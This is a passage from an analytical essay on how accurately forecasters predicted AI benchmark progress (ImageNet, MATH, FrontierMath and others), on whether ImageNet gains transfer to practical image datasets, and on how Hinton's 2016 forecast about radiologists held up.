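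The forecasts showed no overall bias because their errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the share prices of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance.

The median forecast for the number of computer vision papers posted online in the two years to February 2023 was about 44,700, but researchers posted about 37,100. The largest miss in the computing category was on graphics cards, where forecasters expected almost three times as much performance per dollar in January 2022 as buyers got. Even a forecaster who understood AI very well could have missed the cause Prieto gives, which is the price spike that followed the pandemic, when supply chains broke down and cryptocurrency miners were buying cards.

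Prieto is cautious about the obvious explanation that AI was improving quickly on tests while its wider influence lagged behind. Some of the other measures have little to do with AI. For instance, the computing questions covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over a few months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

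The forecasts were not very accurate overall. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve. A Metaculus employee who replied to the analysis thought both comparisons could be misleading.

The employee pointed out that even a perfect forecast often scores worse than a flat one. The sum of two dice has 11 possible values, so a flat forecast gives each of them a 1 in 11 chance. Only the sums from 5 to 9 are more likely than that, so someone who knew the exact odds would beat the flat forecast only when one of those sums came up. That happens on 67% of throws, which is slightly less often than the tournament's forecasters beat a flat forecast.

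The second objection was that many of these questions closed more than a year before their results were known, which is unusual for Metaculus. On a typical question, people can update their forecasts until shortly before the answer is known, so comparing scores at closing time puts the AI questions at a disadvantage. The employee suggested averaging each forecast's score over the time the question was open, but expected this to change the numbers more than the overall conclusion. The employee also asked whether the bias on benchmarks was a statistical accident or would persist in a new set of questions.

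Prieto found no relation between log scores and the time from a question's closing to its result, but the data contain errors. They put the closing date of the January 2022 index question 373 days before the result, which is eight days before the question opened. The dates on Metaculus give 307 days. For the June 2021 index question, the data list 281 days instead of 121.

A log score also doesn't show the direction of an error. The 19 vision questions among the 69 give a clearer pattern when they are grouped by the date of the result:

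| Date of result | Vision questions | Above the middle half | Inside it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2022 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about five of the 19 results would have fallen above the middle half of the forecast distribution. Ten did, six of them for the nearest date. Forecasters were too sure that current records would last a few more months, but they did reasonably well on a date almost two years away.

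On COCO, a test of finding and outlining objects in photographs, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.36, with only 0.3 points between the quartiles. A paper published about a month after the question closed beat the record, and the result was 58.7. By February 2023, the median forecast was 63.49, and the middle half of forecasts spanned more than five points and included the result of 65.4. Prieto noticed that forecasters on another test, PASCAL-Context, also moved their predictions closer to the current record as weeks passed without a new one. The eventual record was unsurprising given the progress of the previous several years.

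These 19 results aren't independent, because most of the tests appear two or three times and one strong model can break several records. There may also be mistakes in the benchmark data. The forecast for Cityscapes, a test of labelling every part of a street scene, stayed below the published record the whole time the question was open, and Prieto couldn't explain why.

### Robust accuracy and the contest of 2021

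In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest on another prediction platform, Hypermind. They asked for the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One of the four was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which measures how well a model copes with pictures that someone has altered to fool it. Formally,

robust accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ min_δ *r*(*xᵢ* + δ),

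where *xᵢ* is a test picture, δ is any change within a set limit, and *r* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets credit for a picture only if it stays right under every permitted change. A common limit lets each colour value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice.

Researchers can't try every possible change to a picture, so they run a program that searches for changes that make the model misclassify it. If the search misses some, the published accuracy is too high. Unlike an ordinary ImageNet score, a record for robust accuracy can therefore fall when someone invents a better attack, even though the model and the pictures are the same.

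| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classify altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |

The two vision results were fairly close to the forecasts and fell inside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside. If the four forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The real chance was higher because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models.

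Robust accuracy was the only score to fall short of its forecast. The best model classified about 66.6% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly when they were altered to fool it, compared with a forecast of 70.4%. Ordinary networks had reached 98.4% on the unaltered pictures years earlier, so a forecaster who knew only the standard CIFAR-10 record would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Steinhardt found it worrying that safety-related performance had progressed more slowly than expected while general capabilities had progressed faster. The robustness result is weak evidence for such a broad contrast, because it is a single miss of 3.8 points and the forecasters had allowed for a miss that large.

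People who forecast a more ambitious kind of robustness have also pushed back their dates. A question on Metaculus is about when image recognition will withstand "unrestricted" adversaries, who can change an image without staying within a fixed limit. An older copy of the site's estimates gives a median date of 2 September 2026, with a range from August 2024 to September 2029. A newer copy gives 13 November 2027. Fewer than 80 people have contributed to the estimate, but the earliest of these dates has already passed.

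The MATH forecast was by far the worst of the four. The record was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. By the first deadline the record had already reached 50.3%, almost the 2025 figure. The paper with that result appeared on the day of the deadline, so the miss would have been much smaller if the contest had ended one day earlier.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000, shared among 60 to 70 people over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a curve people could draw. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He didn't think it would have done the same for MATH.

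Samotsvety, a better-paid team with a strong forecasting record, did no better on MATH. Steinhardt had given it about $2,500 to forecast the score for 2026 and let it make its probability distribution as wide as it wanted. The June 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought Hypermind's much lower forecasts were surprisingly high. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have predicted even lower scores, but he had no recorded forecasts from them to check this.

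### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey found much less underestimation. Epoch AI and two partner organisations reviewed what 421 people had predicted for the end of 2025. The survey asked about five benchmarks related to AI research but no image classification tests, and it recorded 80% intervals from some participants.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
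|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Of the median forecasts for the five benchmarks, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. About 81% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The figure for OSWorld may be out of date, because the organisers raised its result from 66.3% to 72.6% after the review first appeared.

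The participants weren't typical forecasters. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group might be expected to overestimate progress. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

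The FrontierMath forecasts rose sharply after OpenAI's model o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24% partway through the survey. Epoch AI estimates that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before that news and about 10% above it afterwards. The ImageNet forecasters of February 2021 had also just seen a new record, but they treated it as the likely final score, whereas the FrontierMath forecasters expected further gains and slightly overestimated them.

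The 24% figure came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's highest score for the same model was 18.7%. Epoch AI's tests decided the final result, so forecasters were starting from a higher score than those tests had given.

OSWorld scores are even harder to compare over time than those from the early ImageNet competitions. Its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, so the starting score and the result come from different versions of the test. The cautious forecasters had argued that OSWorld depends on understanding what is on a screen, which language models do poorly. Epoch AI thinks they overrated this obstacle, because a program can do many of the tasks without any input from the screen.

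Outside benchmarks, the survey's participants erred in both directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached about $30 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained that figure. Participants overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. In the earlier tournament, forecasters had been slightly too optimistic about economic measures, the opposite of the revenue error here. It is therefore hard to draw a rule such as "benchmarks run ahead of forecasts and business lags behind" from the two sets of results.

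### Is there a general bias?

Forecasters underestimated progress on ImageNet and MATH, but evidence from other AI questions is less one-sided. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. An earlier, smaller series of Metaculus questions showed no bias in either direction.

How new a benchmark is seems to explain more of the errors. MATH was new in 2021, and few people had worked on it. Its early scores came from general language models that hadn't been prepared for long calculations, so those scores were a poor guide to what a determined team could do. Accuracy on LAMBADA, an older test in which a program predicts the last word of a passage, had similarly risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecast that extends a line through the first few scores on a new test will probably be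 too low.

Forecasters overestimate progress when researchers lose interest in a benchmark. The best score on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023, though forecasters had expected it to reach 91.85%. On WikiSQL, in which programs turn questions into database queries, the record stayed at 87.8% over the same period, while the median forecast was 91.6%. The miniImageNet forecasts were also too high. In all three cases, forecasters assumed that researchers would keep trying to beat the record.

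FrontierMath scores started at 2% and the median forecast was still right, so the benchmark doesn't fit a simple rule about new benchmarks. Its forecasters had advantages over the MATH forecasters of 2021, because they had seen scores rise quickly on many new tests and knew that companies were competing on these benchmarks. Cybench scores started much higher, but forecasts for them produced the survey's largest underestimate. Some participants had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a test of hacking skills.

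The length of the forecast also matters. ImageNet was more than ten years old in 2021, but the record for models trained without extra data was still rising, and forecasters guessed too low because they underestimated the chance of a new record within months. A forecaster can reduce this error by checking how often the benchmark's record has been broken. If about half of all four-month periods have brought a new record, a four-month forecast that puts nearly all of its probability on the current score is too confident, even if there has been no new record in the last few weeks.

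### The ImageNet question due in December 2026

The last large test of the ImageNet forecasts is still open. Metaculus' *What will the be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020) covers the top-1 record in several years and is due to resolve for the last time on 13 December 2026. It has had 78 forecasters. On Metaculus, one copy of the estimates from November 2025 has a median of 93.6% for the final date, and another copy has 93.7%.

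The question's title doesn't specify whether models trained on extra data count, and the two shorter questions excluded them even though their titles didn't mention it. If extra data is allowed, the record starts at about 91.1%, and researchers would have to eliminate more than a quarter of the remaining errors to reach the median forecast. If it isn't, they would have to eliminate almost half, because the record without extra data was 88.3% in January 2022.

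Either would be surprising, because the benchmark's overall record has hardly moved since 2022. Forecasters have already overestimated progress on this question once. Their median forecast for December 2024 was 91.9%, but the best well-supported score at that time was about 91.1%. Excluding results that used extra training data would make that miss larger. The closure of Papers with Code may make the final record harder to establish.

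Some of the 78 forecasters probably made their predictions in 2020 or 2021, when the record was rising by a point or more a year, and never updated them. People expected too little change over a few months on the questions that closed in early 2021, but they have probably expected too much over several years on this one.

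## From benchmark score to useful ability: transfer studies and the case of radiology

A forecaster who predicted every ImageNet record correctly would still have needed to work out what the higher scores were useful for. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet also did better on other sets of web photographs, but hardly any better on most of the practical datasets in a later study, such as eye scans and diseased leaves. The best-known forecast of how image recognition would affect a whole occupation failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, but the United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it had then.

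### Other photographs from the web

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of food, bird, car, aircraft, flower and texture images. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The study used three training methods: freezing each network and training only a simple classifier on its output, fine-tuning the whole network, and training the same design from scratch on the new images.

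To average results over easy and hard datasets, the researchers converted each accuracy *p* into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 98% to about 98.7%, because both multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.5. They then measured the correlation between each network's average and its ImageNet accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the networks fell on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

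| Use of the network | Datasets | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with a new classifier | all 12 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | all 12 | 0.96 |
| Design only, trained from scratch | all 12 | 0.55 |
| Design only, trained from scratch | the 5 largest | 0.86 |
| Design only, trained from scratch | the 7 smallest | 0.29 |

The last figure is low enough that it could be due to chance. The fine-tuned networks were also useful, matching or beating the best published results on half of the datasets.

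The researchers got the 0.99 correlation after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. With the versions that developers had put online, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training settings, including label smoothing, which teaches a network to be slightly less than certain of every label, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but on the other datasets they made about as much difference as switching from the worst of the 16 networks to the best. A developer could therefore gain half a point on ImageNet this way and make the frozen network much less useful for other tasks. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

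Pretraining on ImageNet also helped surprisingly little with cars and aircraft. On a set of 196 car models, Inception v4 reached 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% without it. ImageNet has more training pictures of cars than that dataset does, 12,455 against 8,144, but it sorts them into only ten broad types, so a network can score well on ImageNet without learning to tell one model year from the next. Better network designs still scored higher on both the car and aircraft datasets. Across all the datasets, a pretrained network got most of the way to its best result about 17 times faster than one without pretraining.

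### Datasets that people collected for a purpose

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the exercise on six datasets built to solve practical problems. Four came from popular contests on Kaggle, a website where organisations pay for competitions on their own data. The 19 networks ranged from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, included three vision transformers, and scored from 57% to 83% on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned every network on every dataset and searched widely for the best training settings.

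Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the practical tasks, but this relation mostly disappeared among networks above 70%. In the table, the slope is the gain on the practical task, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, associated with one extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy. The last column multiplies the slope by 13 to show the gain associated with a rise from 70% to 83% on ImageNet.

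| Dataset | Task | Slope | Gain for 13 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in an automatic photograph | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Tell four plant diseases from a healthy leaf | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye damage from 0 to 4 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
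| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite pictures | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The line for EuroSAT is flat because the task is too easy, with every network above 60% on ImageNet scoring over 98.5%. The eye scans left room to improve, but a better ImageNet design wasn't the way to do it. The team's best ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on the contest's measure of agreement with doctors, while the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890 and the contest's winner 0.936. The winning team used 88,702 extra scans, more varied alterations of the training pictures and an ensemble. Fang and colleagues found that altering colours and shapes more heavily was enough to add 0.03 to the score.

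The eye dataset had only 732 test images in the main experiment, so a small real gain could have been indistinguishable from random variation. The results also depended on the scoring rule. The melanoma contest scored programs on how well they ranked malignant lesions above harmless ones. Only 8.8% of the lesions were malignant, so a program that called every lesion harmless would have been 91% accurate. The networks' order matched their ImageNet order more closely when they were scored by plain accuracy than by the contest's own measure.

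### How both results can be right

Kornblith worked on both studies, so their different results are unlikely to reflect a simple disagreement between groups of researchers. The range of networks tested can't explain the difference either, because all 16 networks in the earlier study scored above 70% on ImageNet, where the later study found the relation weakest.

Fang and colleagues checked several other explanations. The practical datasets had few categories, but so does CIFAR-10, where they again found a strong relation using their own procedure. The training sets were of similar size in both studies. A network's parameter count didn't predict its results on the practical tasks any better than ImageNet accuracy did.

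"Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?" suggests that the source of the pictures matters most to whether ImageNet gains transfer. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, often through the same photo sites and search engines as ImageNet, and a statistical comparison found that they were closer to ImageNet than the practical datasets were. People often choose photos to post online because they look nice, which makes those photos unlike a camera trap's pictures of a half-hidden animal at night.

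This conjecture is reasonable but doesn't fit all six datasets. The slope was steepest for microscope slides, which look nothing like ImageNet images, and nearly zero for ordinary photographs of cassava leaves. For every dataset except EuroSAT, a network's average score on the other practical datasets added information about its performance that its ImageNet score didn't contain. These tasks seem to need some shared ability that ImageNet measures poorly.

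The two studies also report different things. A correlation of 0.99 for an average over 12 datasets means that networks with higher benchmark scores almost always have higher average scores on those datasets. It doesn't give the size of the gain on any one task, which is what a company that wants to sort leaves needs to know.

Changing the training data sometimes helped where a new network design didn't. One of the CLIP models, which were trained on web images and their captions, took larger images as input and beat all the other networks. With the network design held fixed, CLIP's training data improved results on the tasks of classifying camera trap, protein and cassava leaf images.

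Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet as a guide to which model is better at classifying images in general. The six practical datasets suggest that it is a good guide for web photographs, but that it is worth testing models directly on other kinds of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework also sets conditions for moving from good performance on a task to using the system for some purpose. The decisions people base on the scores must bring real benefits, treat different groups fairly and do no wider harm. Benchmark scores don't measure these conditions, which matter a great deal in medicine.

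### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Hinton made his forecast in 2016 at a machine learning conference in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. According to the website of the podcast Data Skeptic, he said it was "completely obvious" that in five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and added that "it might be ten years". His forecast was therefore for 2021, or perhaps 2026. Some later accounts say ten years "at most", which is firmer than what he said.

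The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two well-known AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Deep learning had just transformed image recognition, and much of a radiologist's work looked like image recognition. ResNet had passed Karpathy's ImageNet score the year before. Hinton also argued, according to a commenter's paraphrase in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, that a program can get far more experience than a doctor because it can train on more scans than anyone could look at in a career. In an interview that a reader posted on the forum of AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, he also pointed out that companies had already developed deep-learning systems for breast and heart imaging.

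Gans separates the prediction that programs would do better than radiologists from the advice to stop training people. The advice depends on a much stronger claim, that programs would do better at nearly everything radiologists do and that hospitals would be able to use them. A mistake would also have been hard to correct, because a country can't quickly replace doctors it didn't train. A doctor who was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke was still a second-year resident eight years later, when The New Republic published the doctor's essay in 2024.

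### Ten years on

On one narrow test, programs caught up with radiologists within about a year. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists.

The economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), estimates that the number of active US radiologists instead grew 10% over the decade, or about 1% a year. A recruiting site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. US residency programmes, which train doctors in a specialty, offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, according to Mousa, quoted in A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025).

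Average pay is either $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the article. Both figures are dated 2025, but the higher one is reported as a 9% rise from the year before, which implies about $524,000 in 2024. The lower figure may therefore be for 2024.

*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones and O'Donnell, 2026) reports that radiologists were still in demand in November 2026, as the ten years ran out. The shortage of 600 in the article's headline refers to the technologists who operate the scanners in the San Francisco Bay Area, not radiologists.

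Hospitals have nevertheless adopted some of the technology. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 AI medical devices by early 2026, three-quarters of them (roughly 1,050) for radiology. The total comes from a weak source, but the share agrees with what Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told the Washington Post, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). Authorised devices are not always used, though, and only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), which summarises Mousa's article.

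### Why the forecast missed

One cause is that the tests were narrow. CheXNet's result was for pneumonia, but a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to notice any abnormality, including those nobody asked about. A hospital would need a program for each kind of abnormality or one program that covers them all.

Scans also differ between hospitals. According to Slashdot's summary, models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used outside the original hospitals. In that worst case, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to 70% and make 300 mistakes in every 1,000 scans instead of 100. The rebuilt ImageNet tests showed a similar weakness, but researchers hadn't yet run them in 2016.

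Radiologists spend about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients, teaching and administration. If programs took over all of the image reading and did it perfectly, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. That would be an enormous change, but not a reason to stop training radiologists. If the total amount of work also grew by 56%, all 100 would still be busy.

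The amount of work for radiologists grew, partly because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance, which had nothing to do with AI. José Luis del Cura, who heads a hospital radiology department in Spain, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI tools have often had the paradoxical effect of increasing demand for radiologists' reports. A forecaster who was right about the technology could easily have missed the growth in work.

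Law and payment rules also protect the job. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that a program missed. Ángel Morales, another of the Spanish radiologists, says that European law requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI. However, the EU's AI law can't have done much to protect the job over the past decade, because its duties for high-risk systems now start only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

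The payment rule doesn't seem to be the only thing limiting the use of AI in radiology. It doesn't stop radiologists from using AI as an assistant, yet about half of them still don't, which suggests that the products aren't yet good enough or aren't worth the trouble. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, however, thinks he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI right now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a commentary from a company in the field, quotes him in order to disagree. If he's right, the payment rule is holding back a change that the technology already allows.

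The narrow tests and the changed images are relevant to Hinton's prediction itself. The other causes would have made his advice wrong even if the prediction had come true on time.

### Where the programs do help

Assodigitale cites an analysis of 43 clinical studies in which doctors found more polyps during colonoscopies with AI assistance than without it. Spotting a polyp on a screen is the kind of image recognition Hinton had in mind, though colonoscopy isn't radiology. Finding more polyps helps patients only if some of them would have become dangerous, so the analysis is good evidence that AI assistance improves detection but weaker evidence that it improves health.

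Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist, rates AI that reads chest and bone X-rays in emergency departments as about equal to an emergency doctor or an ordinary radiologist, and worse than a specialist in that kind of image. He thinks emergency doctors make better diagnoses when they use it, but says it creates more work than it saves, partly because of false alarms such as marking a nipple as a possible tumour. These are one doctor's impressions, not measurements, but they show why whether AI is "better than radiologists" depends, as on ImageNet, on which person is the baseline.

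Langlotz gives an example that helps explain why hospitals might want both a program and a radiologist to read scans. The program finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans and the radiologist finds 90%, so out of 1,000 nodules, the program misses 50 and the radiologist misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 5. If the radiologist misses every nodule that the program misses, together they still miss 50, and the radiologist adds nothing. The value of the pair therefore depends on how much their mistakes differ, which can't be worked out from their accuracy figures alone. If the pair accepts every finding from either one, it also accepts the false alarms of both.

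Hinton has since moved towards this view. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

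The narrower reading is hard to reconcile with his advice. If he had meant only image analysis, people would still have had to be trained for the rest of a radiologist's job, which takes up most of the working day. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he also said he had been too early by about a factor of three, which would extend his five years to about 2031. The forecast still needs a checkable definition of "better".

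### The foot on the scale

In October 2012, the year of AlexNet's win, Karpathy drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same field. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) is subtitled "we are really, really far away" and is built around one photograph, in which a man weighs himself while President Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and the people around them laugh. *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024) gives the caption, which identifies the man as Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, in a locker room at the University of Texas in 2010.

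Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke. Some of the people are only reflections in mirrors. The scale takes up a few white pixels that blend into the background, so the man's pose is the best clue that he is standing on one. A foot that presses on a scale makes the reading go up. Nicholson can't see the foot, he probably cares about his weight, and in a moment the number will confuse him. The others are laughing because they know all this and he doesn't, and it is funnier because the culprit is the president. (Karpathy himself took the locker room for a hallway, so people don't get everything right either.)

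ImageNet hardly tests whether a program can work out what is happening in a picture. Its 1,000 categories include "weighing machine" and "suit". If a photo of someone in a suit leaning on a scale were labeled "suit", a program that answered "suit" would get full marks without working out who was doing what to whom. Neither a top-1 score of 91% nor one of 60% shows whether the program can predict what a scale does when someone leans on it. Zitnick, who had compared people with programs in 2010, later told Vice that recognition was "basically solved" compared with 1984, but that AI also needed reasoning.

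The post is hard to score as a forecast because "very, very far" gives no date or probability. Karpathy was more specific about method. He doubted that much more data from images, video and text, plus a better learning algorithm, would be enough, and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. Ten years later, CoCa had learned to write captions from web pictures and their text, without a body. Writing a caption falls well short of explaining the joke, but it is some progress using the method he doubted.

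Today's multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, can attempt questions like the ones on Karpathy's list. High scores on other tests that involve pictures don't establish how well the models answer such questions. On OSWorld, for example, a program can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. The photograph he discussed is also a poor test now, because his explanation of it has been online since 2012 and a model trained on web text may have learned it.

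A better test would use new photographs, with separate questions about who can see the foot, what the scale will read, and what the man will think. It would also include nearly identical scenes in which the foot rests on the floor beside the scale or the man is looking straight at the foot. A model that had only learned to associate such scenes with the joke would get these wrong.
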